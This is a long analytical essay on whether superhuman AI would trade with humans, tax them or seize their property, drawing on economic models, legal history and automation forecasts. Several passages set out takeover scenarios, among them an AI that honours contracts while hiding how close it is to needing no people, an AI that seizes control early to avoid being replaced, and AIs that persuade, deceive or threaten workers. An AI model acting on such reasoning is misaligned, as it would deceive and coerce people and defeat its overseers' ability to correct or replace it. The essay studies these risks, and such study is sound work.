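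The threat of punishment deters theft only if carrying it out costs people less than the theft does. Suppose an AI steals $1 million worth of zinc, and recovering the metal and punishing the AI would cost $3 million. People would do better to accept the loss, and an AI that knows this will steal. Thompson compares this to the crime that societies tolerate because stopping all of it would cost too much. An AI might take advantage of this by stealing many small amounts, unless the government was willing to punish some thefts at a loss to deter others.

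Next, Thompson supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. If the local AI robs people, they can move some of their production to a rival's territory, so a patient AI takes only a moderate amount, which he calls skimming. The threat of leaving works only if a rival takes less, perhaps because it has little use for zinc, and if the AIs don't collude. It also protects metalworkers, who can leave, better than the owners of a zinc mine, who would have to leave the mine behind for the AI to keep.

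In the third case, people have nowhere to go, so they depend on the ruler's stake in its subjects' output, which the economist Mancur Olson called an encompassing interest. A bandit passing through a village takes everything, but one who plans to stay takes less so that the villagers will plant again next year. Thompson argues that a dominant AI would behave like the bandit who stays.

Let S be what the AI gets by seizing everything in the first year, and s what it gets in each later year, when people have less reason to produce. Let T be the amount it could take every year as a tax without discouraging them. Taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ). Seizing everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that taxation is at least as good when T ≥ S(1 − δ) + δs, which rearranges to

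δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The right-hand side is the extra amount the AI gains this year by taking everything. The left-hand side is what seizing yields in the first year minus what it yields in a later year, discounted by one year. With S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, the condition becomes 90δ ≥ 60, so the AI taxes if δ is at least 0.67. At δ = 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and seizing is worth 190. At δ = 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and seizing is worth 110, so the AI takes everything. The same condition applies to skimming when rivals are nearby, except that later income falls because people have left.

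Thompson expects a superhuman AI to be patient because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. He warns that trying to build AIs that care only about the near future could make a powerful AI more destructive. Some researchers favour this approach because such AIs might seek less power.

But an AI that expects to exist for a long time may not expect to stay in charge. If a rival had a 40% chance of displacing it each year, even a perfectly patient ruler would act as if δ were 0.6 and take everything now. Rivals therefore help people who can move away, but they may also make the local AI rob those who can't sooner.

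### Taxation is still coercion

An AI that taxed people in this way would be coercing them rather than cooperating with them, and it would spare them because they were useful. People would rather be left alone, and they would get nothing in return for the tax, which Thompson himself calls a kind of theft. The tax is a form of lasting extraction, in which people keep enough to go on producing.

In Thompson's model, the AI stops trading as soon as it is too strong to punish. He assumes that buying zinc honestly is then worth less to the AI than what it could still steal each year from people it had already robbed. His argument can explain why an AI would choose mild violence over severe violence, but it doesn't show that cooperation would outperform both.

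The tax could also be very high. Suppose people would produce 100 units untaxed, and 1 unit less for every percentage point of tax. An AI that wanted the most revenue would set the rate at 50%. People would then produce 50 units and keep 25, a quarter of what they would have had without the tax. If taxes discouraged production less, the AI would set a higher rate.

Thompson suggests that the AI might encourage investment by limiting its own power, for example by fixing a tax schedule or promising not to take property without due process. Human rulers have sometimes done this. But a ruler that nobody can resist would struggle to make such a promise believable, because it could change the rules once people had built something worth taking.

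He applies the same reasoning to slavery. An AI that owned people would feed, heal and teach them whenever this increased what it could extract, and it would avoid torture that reduced their output. But this reasoning gives the AI no incentive to protect people whose care costs more than they produce, such as many who are old or seriously ill, or to set anyone free.

### Payment in advance

Thompson's last case is an AI with only one chance to take anything. This could happen if many AIs had weak and temporary claims on the same people. Such an AI has no use for a yearly tax, since it won't be there to collect again. But people can limit what it takes by refusing to produce more than they need to survive.

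The idea comes from the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa. The AI would take any surplus people produced, so they keep their stocks low and offer to produce more only if it pays first. They then deliver, because the AI would take what little they have if they broke their promise.

The AI must wait for the goods, so it pays only if it is patient enough. In the model, the value of buying, discounted for the delay, must at least equal the value of ignoring people and looking elsewhere. If the zinc is worth 10 to the AI after payment and ignoring people is worth 6, the AI pays when it values later delivery at least 60% as much as immediate delivery. Otherwise it leaves people alone, living at bare subsistence.

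This argument is the closest Thompson comes to showing that a much stronger AI would choose real trade. It assumes the AI can't force people to work, although he elsewhere discusses slavery as something a dominant AI might practise. It also applies only to what people have yet to make. Refined zinc may not exist until someone produces it, but the ore is already in the ground and could be seized. Similarly, the Dutch East India Company didn't need the Banda islanders' consent to take nutmeg trees that were already growing.

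### When machines replace people

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor escape it, and the AI is impatient. But this conclusion depends on the tax being worth more to the AI than its income after a seizure. He assumes this throughout, reasoning that people who have lost everything produce less and that the AI still benefits from their comparative advantage.

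If machines can do the work, income after a seizure needn't fall. The AI could take the mines and farms and replace the workers with machines. Its replacement income in later years would then depend on how productive the machines are. With S at 100 and T at 40 as before, how patient the AI must be for people to be protected rises quickly as that income grows.

| Yearly income after seizure (s) | Lowest δ at which the AI taxes |
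|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.86 |
| 39 | 0.98 |
| 40 or more | None |

Once s reaches T, the AI gains more in the first year by seizing everything and loses nothing later, so people aren't protected however patient the AI is. Being able to move to a rival doesn't protect them either, because the local AI no longer loses income when they leave. Payment in advance also fails, because the AI would have no reason to buy people's zinc if it could produce its own for less than it would have to pay them.

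Patience can even make an AI more likely to seize everything when machines are expensive to build. Suppose they cost 80 in the first year and bring in 50 in every later year. Seizing everything would leave the AI with 20 in the first year, while taxing people would bring 40 every year. At δ = 0.5, taxation is worth 80 and seizure 70, so the AI taxes. At δ = 0.9, taxation is worth 400 and seizure 470, so it takes everything. The patient AI accepts a lower income in the first year in return for a higher one afterwards. In this case, building AIs that care only about the near future might help people, contrary to Thompson's warning.

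The objection applies to Salib and Goldstein's model too. In it, trade keeps producing value for as long as it lasts, but a victorious AI gets 5,000 and nothing more. It's hard to see why production would stop after a takeover. An AI looking for prime numbers would go on finding them, with more computers than before. If machines produced 2 a round for it after the attack, trade worth 3 a round would need nearly 5,000 rounds to catch up without discounting. With discounting, trade would catch up only if δ were above about 0.9998. If the machines produced 3 or more a round, trade would never catch up.

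If the 5,000 already includes everything the AI will ever produce after winning, then an AI in control of all the world's surviving resources could produce only a limited amount, while two trading partners could produce an unlimited amount together. This might be true if human work remained indispensable, but that assumption already contains much of what the model is meant to show.

A better defence is that the AI might be able to build machines where nobody lives and still trade with people or tax them. Replacement income is a reason for seizure only to the extent that the machines need land, energy or materials that people are using. The AI might expand into unused deserts and mineral deposits first. This defence weakens as the AI uses up the easily exploited sites, and it barely applies to people who live above the best ore.

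Because their proposed rights protect people only while humans have something to offer, Salib and Goldstein hope that people can learn new skills that complement what AIs do, perhaps with the help of brain-computer interfaces. They also expect AIs to invest in human workers, as American companies invest in factories and training abroad. That could keep trade worthwhile for longer. But an AI would compare the return from improving people with the return from improving machines, and it could make as many copies of a better machine as its materials allowed.

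Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people. He argues that it would have little reason to rob them but might harm them by accident, for instance through pollution. People could then pay it to stop, and the greater the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. But they would need to own something the AI wanted, and a strong enough AI could take it instead of accepting it as payment.

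## Whether AIs would need laws that also protect humans

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that shared law could keep the peace between humans and robots even if nobody needed human work. *Prefer Law to Values* (Hanson 2009) compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell, so she cares much more about low prices and little theft than about her new neighbours' values. Hanson thinks people could live well off their property among robots with a wide range of values, as long as the robots used the same law with people as with one another.

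In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson asked why working people don't band together and take everything retirees own. He answered that organising the theft would take a lot of resources, and that each success would make the next theft easier to organise, so anyone who joined in would have more reason to fear becoming a later victim.

Guive Assadi's essay *The case for AI property rights*, last edited in January 2026, revived this argument. Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, expects AIs to need secure property because they will have to trade and invest with one another. Unlike Salib and Goldstein's proposal, his argument doesn't depend on AIs wanting to buy human labour, because he thinks robbing even completely idle humans would make every other owner feel less safe. He also doesn't think respect for property has to come from human instinct, since hunter-gatherers often forced successful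 hunters to share their kills.

### How one seizure could threaten other owners

Assadi's main example is Alaska, where non-federal property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could easily win a war if Alaskans resisted. He thinks they hold back mainly because seizing the property would destroy trust in property rights everywhere. But Alaskans also elect members of Congress and have relatives in other states, so the example can't show how much the fear of losing that trust protects them.

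Assadi also cites Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned crops. In *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview for the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), he said that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. A civil war was wrecking the economy at the same time, so the confiscations caused only part of this decline. The Bolsheviks also threatened nearly everyone who owned a farm or a factory, whereas AIs could choose to take property only from humans.

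Whether the fear of being next would deter an AI from seizing human property depends on how much humans own. Suppose humans own a share h of everything, and the AIs seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already owns. Each AI's wealth is then multiplied by 1/(1 − h). If the seizure also creates a probability r that the AI will later lose everything in the same way, the AI gains on average whenever r is less than h. The added risk would therefore have to exceed 50% to deter the AI if humans owned half of everything, but only 0.1% if they owned 0.1%. Any economic damage from the seizure would lower these thresholds.

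So the precedent protects small human holdings much better than large ones, but humans will start out owning nearly everything. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. It predicts that the human residents would soon hold almost all the power despite the laws. Hanson has a more modest hope. He expects people's savings to buy them a comfortable but not central place in a vastly richer world.

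AIs might also try to limit the precedent by taking property only from owners who do no work. Filan raised this with Assadi, who replied that AIs will expect newer models to make them useless too. An obsolete AI living on its savings could lose them under the same rule as a human, so AIs that still work would have reason to oppose it. Even the most capable AIs, which might never become obsolete, could worry that the rule would lead weaker AIs to stop working for them.

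Filan wasn't sure this would restrain the strongest AIs. If the strongest AIs did 60% of the work and weaker AIs did the rest, the strongest could seize the weaker ones' computers and use them to run more copies of themselves. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy their computers first. He also said the economy might always need small, cheap models for repetitive jobs, so the strongest AIs would just have to build replacements. But the replacements needn't own anything, so the strongest AIs could still gain whatever the old models had saved.

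### One AI, a few, or many

If a single AI outgrew everyone else, it would have no other owners to frighten. Assadi accepts this, but he puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve their own software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips, at only 5–10%. In the model he uses, this happens if each doubling of total research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency. He thinks there may be about an even chance that recent AI research met that condition. He expects lower returns once AIs can't add chips and must produce all their own data, though he calls the underlying estimates extremely noisy.

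The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* says the number of AIs is hard to predict. Even if several emerged, they might merge or build one successor to pursue a combination of their goals.

Slow progress could still leave very few independent decision-makers. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an essay that ends up largely agreeing with Hanson, describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is being robbed. Someone who wants to rob a minority must secretly recruit a majority, measured by power, and anyone they approach might report them. Among a million equally strong and independent AIs, they would have to recruit 500,001. If the million are copies of five systems, and the copies of each system act together, only three systems would need to agree.

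A few rival AIs might still protect humans by watching one another. An AI that took human land and power stations would grow stronger, which would give its rivals a reason to stop it. Britain had similar reasons for guaranteeing Belgium's neutrality in 1839. It went to war when Germany invaded Belgium in 1914, but Belgium still spent four years under occupation.

But rivals can also keep the balance of power by dividing a victim among themselves. Russia, Prussia and Austria all had treaties with Poland, yet they divided it in three stages between 1772 and 1795, partly so that none of them would gain too much on the others. AIs that could value land and machinery precisely might agree on shares more easily than eighteenth-century ministers did.

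### Drawing a line between AI owners and human owners

Seizing property frightens other owners only if they think the same could happen to them. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of a farmer who takes eggs from his hens. Nobody concludes from this that he will steal from his neighbours, and AIs could likewise rob humans without losing one another's trust.

People have drawn such lines among themselves. In July 1290, a statute of the English king Edward I confirmed that free landholders could sell their land without their lord's permission. That same month, Edward ordered all Jews to leave England and took over their houses and the debts owed to them. Christian landholders did not conclude that they would be next, and the statute remained a foundation of English land law. English Jews had been direct dependants of the king, with their own branch of the royal exchequer,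 so everyone knew whom the order covered.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* identifies an obvious boundary between humans and robots as the main danger. Such a boundary lets each member of the majority expect the others to join in seizing the minority's property, so nobody has to risk organising a plot. It also makes the seizure look like a special case, which reduces the fear that another will follow. Hanson therefore hopes for a wide range of robots and robot-human combinations, and warns against separate laws for humans and robots. He adds that members of a well-integrated group would hear of a plan against them early and could suggest robbing someone else.

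*Consider granting AIs freedom* similarly favours bringing AIs under a common legal framework, because excluding them would cause mutual mistrust to escalate. A shared framework would blur the line between people and AIs only while they worked and owned things together. If firms gradually replaced their human staff and partners with AIs, the line would become clear again without anyone planning it.

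Assadi compares humans to a man selling ice cream on a beach. The man couldn't run Amazon and may not understand how it is organised, but Amazon doesn't take his stall. Assadi thinks AIs could use institutions that humans can't understand and still respect the simpler kinds of property that humans do understand. But Amazon's managers live under the same courts and police as the ice-cream seller, and his stall is worth almost nothing to them.

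Filan raised the case of pigs, which people kill without worrying that a future AI might treat humans the same way. Assadi replied that most people have never thought about this, whereas AIs will know that more capable AIs are coming. He wondered whether he should go back to being vegetarian. Filan's impression is that most people who work on AI risk aren't vegetarian, although they have presumably thought more than most people about beings more capable than humans.

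### Settlers and the people they dispossessed

Settlers whose own property was secure often traded with the people they were dispossessing. In seventeenth-century Massachusetts, colonists bought furs from Native Americans and for some years accepted wampum, shell beads that Native Americans made, as legal money. This trade didn't give the two groups equal rights to land.

In 1823 the United States Supreme Court ruled in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* that Native Americans had a right to occupy their land but could not sell full title to private buyers. Only the government could buy out their right. The ruling gave settlers a clear chain of ownership, but it also let the government set the price, since no one else could lawfully buy. In 1829 Georgia barred Native Americans from testifying in cases involving white people. The Cherokee had a written constitution and many prosperous farms, but they could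 do little in a Georgia court about a white neighbour who stole their cattle.

There is little sign that white landowners and their lenders became nervous when the government expelled the Cherokee, as we would expect if expropriating one group frightened all other owners. During the 1830s British investors lent large sums to American states for canals and banks, and settlers rushed to buy land in the South. A financial crisis ended the boom in 1837, but its causes lay in banking and cotton prices.

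Assadi argues that expelling the Cherokee was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because it made other Native American nations less willing to trust American offers and so worsened later wars. If he is right, the precedent did some damage to trust, but mainly among other Native Americans, who could expect the same treatment. AIs that took everything from all humans at once would have no other humans left to negotiate with.

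He also points out that conquerors have rarely taken everything. The British did not confiscate all property in India, and some precolonial royal families kept their lands until 1948. He considers nineteenth-century Tasmania the clearest case in which total expropriation served the expropriators. The technological gap there was unusually wide, and the Aboriginal Tasmanians had no central authority to negotiate with. Even there, a government agent persuaded many of the survivors to leave their land by making promises that the colony didn't keep.

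Assadi concludes that expropriation tends to be more severe when the gap between two societies is wider. That pattern would put humans at greater risk from a superhuman AI. He thinks the danger is greatest if a powerful society of AIs meets humanity suddenly, and smaller if AIs develop gradually inside organisations they share with people. However, the Cherokee lost their land despite decades of contact, treaties and shared ways of farming.

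### What protects the weak today

Many weak groups and countries keep their property. Liechtenstein has no army and could not stop Switzerland or Austria from annexing it. But annexing it would bring them little, and other European countries would object. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, a coalition led by the United States drove it out. The rule against annexing other countries and the importance of Kuwait's oil both gave the coalition reason to act. Kuwait was safe once someone much stronger than Iraq took its side. Humans could not count on such help if all the strongest parties were AIs that wanted human land.

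Other groups are safe because they are useful. Salib and Goldstein note that governments seldom tax foreign companies so heavily that their rights become worthless, because that would forfeit the gains from dealing with them. In 1972 Idi Amin expelled most of Uganda's Asian minority and handed their businesses to his supporters, many of whom couldn't run them. The economy suffered badly. Much of that damage came from losing the owners' skills, so the example gives an AI little reason to spare owners whose skills it doesn't need.

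Hanson compares future humans to retirees, who contribute little paid work. But most retirees can vote, they have children and friends who care about them, and working people expect to grow old themselves. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* acknowledges that compassion might account for much of retirees' safety. It suggests looking instead at people whom most others wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. Its impression, which it says isn't based on extensive research, is that these people usually fare badly, but better than they would without law.

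### Whether AIs would need courts that humans can use

Human strangers rely on courts partly because they can't see whether the other person means to keep a promise. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that AIs could inspect one another's minds, or redesign themselves so that other AIs could see that they were trustworthy. Two AIs could also watch a third being built that both trusted to represent them. Humans couldn't safely join this kind of arrangement because they couldn't tell an honest design from a fraudulent one.

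Assadi replies that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so access to another AI's code might not reveal its intentions. One party could hide a back door in a jointly built enforcer, and weaker AIs might lack the skill to find it. If he is right, AIs will still have to judge one another partly by past behaviour, and a reputation for theft could put an AI at a disadvantage.

Even perfectly honest AIs would sometimes disagree about what a contract required, so they would probably want some way to settle disputes. It wouldn't have to be open to humans. From the 1840s until 1943, British and American residents of China answered to their own countries' courts there, though they did business with Chinese people every day. AIs could similarly keep a separate system, and might let humans use it for small commercial claims but not for claims to land.

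### Losing property without a seizure

Humans could also lose most of what they own through laws that apply equally to everyone. Suppose a plot of land earns an AI 300 a year and a human farmer 100. A tax of 150 a year on every such plot would leave the AI with 150 and force the farmer to sell. AIs that used land well would have no reason to feel threatened by the tax.

Inflation can have similarly uneven effects. In 1923 it wiped out the savings of Germans who held cash and bonds, while owners of land and factories kept much of their wealth. A government run by AIs could do the same to people whose pensions did not rise with prices.

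Even without taxes or inflation, people's share of wealth could shrink if AIs were better at investing. If people owned 90% of all wealth and earned 5% a year on it, while AIs earned 20%, the human share would fall to about 38% after 20 years and 4% after 40. People would by then be seven times as rich, unless the prices of land and energy had risen faster. AIs would also have less to gain from seizing the smaller share. People could slow the decline by buying shares in AI-run companies, but they would depend on those companies to report and pay out profits honestly.

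The Osage of Oklahoma show how badly this dependence can end. They kept the rights to the oil under their reservation, and by the 1920s it had made them extremely rich. Congress then required many of them to have guardians, usually white businessmen or lawyers, who controlled their spending. The Osage still owned the oil, but guardians overcharged them and stole from them, and some white residents murdered Osage people to inherit their oil income. A superhuman AI that managed people's affairs could exploit them more subtly, and they might never find out.

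### Whether law changes anything

Some scholars doubt that law has much influence on powerful parties. Realists in international relations argue that states obey international law only when it suits them, since no world government can enforce it. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson similarly found that neighbours in close-knit communities settle disputes mostly through informal norms and reputation. If either view applied to AIs, the rules humans wrote would matter much less than the underlying incentives.

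Salib and Goldstein reply that AI companies, judges and police already live under a legal system. A judge is unlikely to enforce an AI's contract if the law calls the AI property, even if enforcing it might be sensible for humanity as a whole. A company is unlikely to give an obsolete AI a bank account unless the law requires it. They also note that informal norms work best among people who deal with each other repeatedly, but an economy full of AIs would involve vast numbers of strangers.

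This is a good answer while human officials can still enforce the law. Once AIs far outmatched them, relations between the two would look much more like the world that realists describe. Hanson's suggestion for preserving human interests, in *Chalmers Reply #2*, has the same problem. He suggests that older generations pay younger ones, under enforceable contracts, to keep particular loyalties. He thinks this is more workable than trying to prove that AIs and all their successors will have good values. Eventually, though, the younger generations would decide whether to enforce the contracts.

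Law can also matter without enforcement if it shows each side what the other intends. Salib and Goldstein compare AI rights to nuclear agreements under which rivals share information and check each other's weapons. Game theorists call an outcome a focal point if people settle on it because each expects the others to. Existing property records could be a focal point for AIs because the records already list who owns what, and AIs would have to negotiate any other division. Assadi's argument depends on AIs losing more than they would gain by switching to another division. AIs would give up little by keeping the existing records as long as people owned little that AIs wanted, but under those records people also own all of the Earth's privately owned farmland.

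## How long AI would depend on human work and infrastructure

An AI needs electricity and working chips, and at present it gets both from people. If everyone stopped work tomorrow, most power stations would shut down within hours or days, and AIs running on the grid would stop too. This gives an AI a reason to avoid violence against people even if it has no interest in trade or law. How well that reason protects people depends on how long AIs need human work and on whether they could get it without a fair bargain.

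### Where machines still need human hands

Chip factories are already highly automated. Overhead rails carry silicon wafers between machines, and software schedules the steps. But people install, adjust and repair the machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Its newest model arrives in about 250 crates, and about 250 engineers need six months to assemble it. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had more than 80,000 employees at the end of 2024.

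Operators can run much of a power station from a control room, but crews have to overhaul turbines, replace transformers and repair lines after storms. The United States has more than 100,000 power-line workers. Dams and solar farms can run longer without attention, so an AI that had secured their power might keep running for weeks or months during a general strike.

Data centres need far fewer people. A large one takes thousands of workers to build but usually no more than a few hundred to run. The operating staff are essential because hardware often fails. During 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model (released in 2024) on 16,384 chips, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, mostly from faulty hardware. Software restarted the training almost every time, but it couldn't replace broken parts.

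Some mines and railways already run with few people on site. In Western Australia, operators in Perth supervise driverless iron ore lorries and trains about 1,500 kilometres away, though mechanics still service them at the mines. Container ships sail with crews of about twenty. Other industries can also depend heavily on a small workforce. Chipmakers' suppliers melt silicon in crucibles of very pure quartz, and most of that quartz comes from around one small town in North Carolina, where a hurricane stopped mining in September 2024.

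Few of today's robots could take over these jobs. Factories worldwide use more than four million robots, but most are fixed arms that repeat a programmed movement. Activant Capital's *Robots* (2026), an investor's report, says the Japanese manufacturer FANUC alone has installed more than a million. Figure, which makes humanoid robots that could in principle move around a plant built for people, had shipped about 150 in total when investors valued it at $39 billion in 2025.

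### How fast robots could take over

Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that poor control has held robots back more than poor hardware has. Factory arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over fifty years. Since the 1940s, people have used remote-controlled machines for skilled work, such as handling radioactive material. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, expects that an AI able to do every job people do remotely could also operate such machines.

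Robots would then be cheap compared with workers. A $30,000 robot that replaced someone costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of working day and night. Even if it worked at a quarter of human speed, it would pay for itself in less than six months. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500.

Binder estimates how fast an economy of such machines could grow, using United States government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. If a single industry's 100 robots and their factories could build another 100 in a year, after replacing whatever wore out, the industry would double every year. With many industries, each needs the others' products, and a method from the mathematician John von Neumann gives the fastest rate at which they can all grow together. Today's economy grows much more slowly because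 new factories would have no workers to staff them, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce.

| Assumption | Time for a fully automated economy to double |
|---|---|
| American production methods of 2017, maximum reinvestment | About 1 year |
| The same, allowing for construction delays | Well under 2 years |
| Only half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels, at today's costs | Closer to 2 years than 1 |

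Growth would start more slowly because few suitable robots exist. In Binder's model, if AI that could do human cognitive work arrived today, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

These estimates assume no new technology, but superhuman AI would presumably invent some. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of Forethought, discusses three phases in which AI first directs human workers, then runs factories that can build copies of themselves, and finally manufactures things atom by atom. The paper also discusses the case for an economy that doubles every week, which would turn 1,000 robots into a million in ten weeks. Binder's yearly doubling has firmer support because it is based on how factories already work.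 At either rate, AI would stop needing human manual labour during the second phase.

Some tasks might take longer to automate. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. If production doubled every year, that would take a little over four years. A few such tasks needn't slow growth much, but an AI running an economy 20 times the size of today's could still depend on people, because the whole economy would stop if the people doing those tasks left.

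An AI might not have to replace all human workers before it could do without them. If it could run 1% of today's industry by itself and double that every year, it would reach the present level in less than seven years, and a patient AI might accept that delay. But Binder's method assumes that industry works the same way at any size, so his tables can't show how small an independent economy could be. One that small might be unable to support the thousands of specialised suppliers behind an ASML machine.

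### Reasons to expect a slower change

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world much more gradually. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity. They argue that AI brings benefits and harms when people put it to use, and that this takes time because companies must build products, workers must learn to use them, and organisations and laws must adapt.

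In slides with the same title, Narayanan says AI's main effects will unfold over decades. One of his examples is the self-driving car, which took decades to develop because it had to learn on real roads, where mistakes are dangerous. Another is the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists because, he said, AI would do their job better within five years. Forecasters still expect radiology to grow, however. The roboticist Brooks similarly thinks a technology takes decades, roughly a human lifetime, to spread widely enough to reshape the world economy.

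Narayanan and Kapoor don't think AI would escape these limits by improving itself, because many of them lie outside the AI. They also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. A president, for example, needn't be the cleverest person in the country to be powerful, because officials and soldiers follow the president's orders. A superhuman AI with no robots and no authority over people could have little power and remain dependent on humans for a long time.

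The distinction is useful, but intelligence can help an AI gain power. It could advise a president, earn money, or design the robots it lacks. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the keenest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals still lack a good AI tool for detecting sepsis, but 76% of doctors in one study had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks the most important users will be AI companies, governments and armed forces. It also notes that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the slow progress of self-driving cars may only show that early AI learned inefficiently.

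The AI Futures Project accepts that building robots and refitting factories will meet more obstacles than adopting chatbots. Widespread use of chatbots, such as by doctors, doesn't give AI a way to repair power lines. Binder expects competition to eliminate most of the delay, since a country that banned robots would fall behind one that allowed them. He thinks slow adoption might postpone the change by a few years but couldn't prevent it.

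Narayanan and Kapoor have the better evidence about how organisations have adopted technology so far. But they reject the idea that AI could rapidly become superhuman, and consider it futile to predict what comes after the world they describe. Their account therefore gives reasons to expect a long period of dependence before AI becomes superhuman, but much less evidence about how long that dependence would last afterwards. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens adds that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

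In a May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan note that attackers can use AI to cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt it. An AI might therefore be able to do great damage years before robots could keep it running. Slow adoption would lengthen that period, during which the AI's need for human workers might be one of the main things restraining it.

### A reason to wait

Dependence on people gives an AI a reason to postpone an attack, but not to abandon it. An AI that planned to seize everything once robots could run the mines and power stations would honour its contracts in the meantime and help build the robots. A friendly AI would do the same, so people could learn little about an AI's intentions from its behaviour. As the robots spread, people would have the motive Fearon describes for fighting while they could still win, and the AI would have a motive to hide how close it was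 to managing without them.

An AI that expected its owner to replace it might not be able to wait until machines could run without people. If that took another eight years and the AI had a 30% chance of being replaced each year, it would have only about a 6% chance of lasting that long. It might do better to seize control early and make people keep the machines running.

Dependence also protects only the people whose work an AI needs, and those they are willing to defend. If 50 million people kept its chips, power and transport going, they would be about 0.6% of humanity. Those workers would need farmers, doctors and teachers, so the number of people the AI relied on would be considerably larger. The workers might also refuse to work if the AI attacked their relatives or country. But an AI could treat the regions with chip factories well and take land and energy from people elsewhere, as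 long as the workers it needed didn't strike in protest.

### Getting work without a fair bargain

An AI that needs people's work could pay them honestly, but it could also persuade, deceive or threaten them. Even honest payment might not protect workers for long, because contracts that each benefit both sides could together end the AI's need for the people who signed them. Those people may not realize this is happening. A technician who replaces a server rarely knows what it is used for, and a firm that makes robot parts may not know who will control the robots.

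AI is already better than skilled people at some kinds of persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the changes in ratings with those after a chat about a non-political topic.

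| Persuader | Average gain in agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. In the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

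False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people were poor at telling which were false. An AI willing to lie could therefore easily find something persuasive to say.

The fourth experiment tested whether AI could also change what people did. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity. Talking to the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while talking to a canvasser increased it by about 7 pence.

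These effects mostly faded within months. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. An AI could still use a short-lived effect to get a delivery or a repair, but to keep a power station staffed for years, it would have to persuade people repeatedly or pay them.

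The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and nobody asked them to do anything dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The experiments don't refute this, since giving a few pence to charity isn't clearly against anyone's interests. But an AI would seldom need to ask people for a sacrifice. Repairing a server for good wages benefits the technician at the time, even if it later helps the AI do without technicians.

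Threats might work better for an AI than they have for human rulers, because it could watch every worker through cameras. It would still have trouble supervising experts. An engineer who resented the AI could damage a chip-printing machine in ways that were hard to trace, so paying engineers well would probably be safer than threatening them. Miners and drivers, whose work is easier to check, would have less protection from threats.

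### Partnerships between unlike species

Mutually beneficial relationships can last even between very unequal partners. In Ethiopia, wolves walk among herds of gelada monkeys and usually leave the young alone. The wolves catch rodents in 67% of their attempts among the monkeys and 25% elsewhere, so they may spare the young to avoid being driven away. People could wipe out honeybees but protect them because bees pollinate crops. An AI might keep people safe for something they provided, or might want to provide in future.

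One argument for expecting cooperation to outperform violence is that greater ability makes it easier to cooperate with people or avoid them, not just to harm them, so it doesn't by itself make violence more attractive. But greater ability also makes partners easier to replace. For example, almond growers in California rent more than two million beehives each spring to pollinate their orchards. Plant breeders have developed almond trees that can fertilise themselves, and growers who plant them need fewer hives.

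Something similar happens between clover and the bacteria in its roots. Clover feeds the bacteria, and they supply it with nitrogen in return. Researchers in Michigan compared bacteria from ordinary plots with bacteria from plots that had received nitrogen fertiliser for 22 years. The bacteria from the fertilised plots had become less helpful to clover. Such partnerships are most likely to last when neither side can get the same benefit more easily elsewhere.

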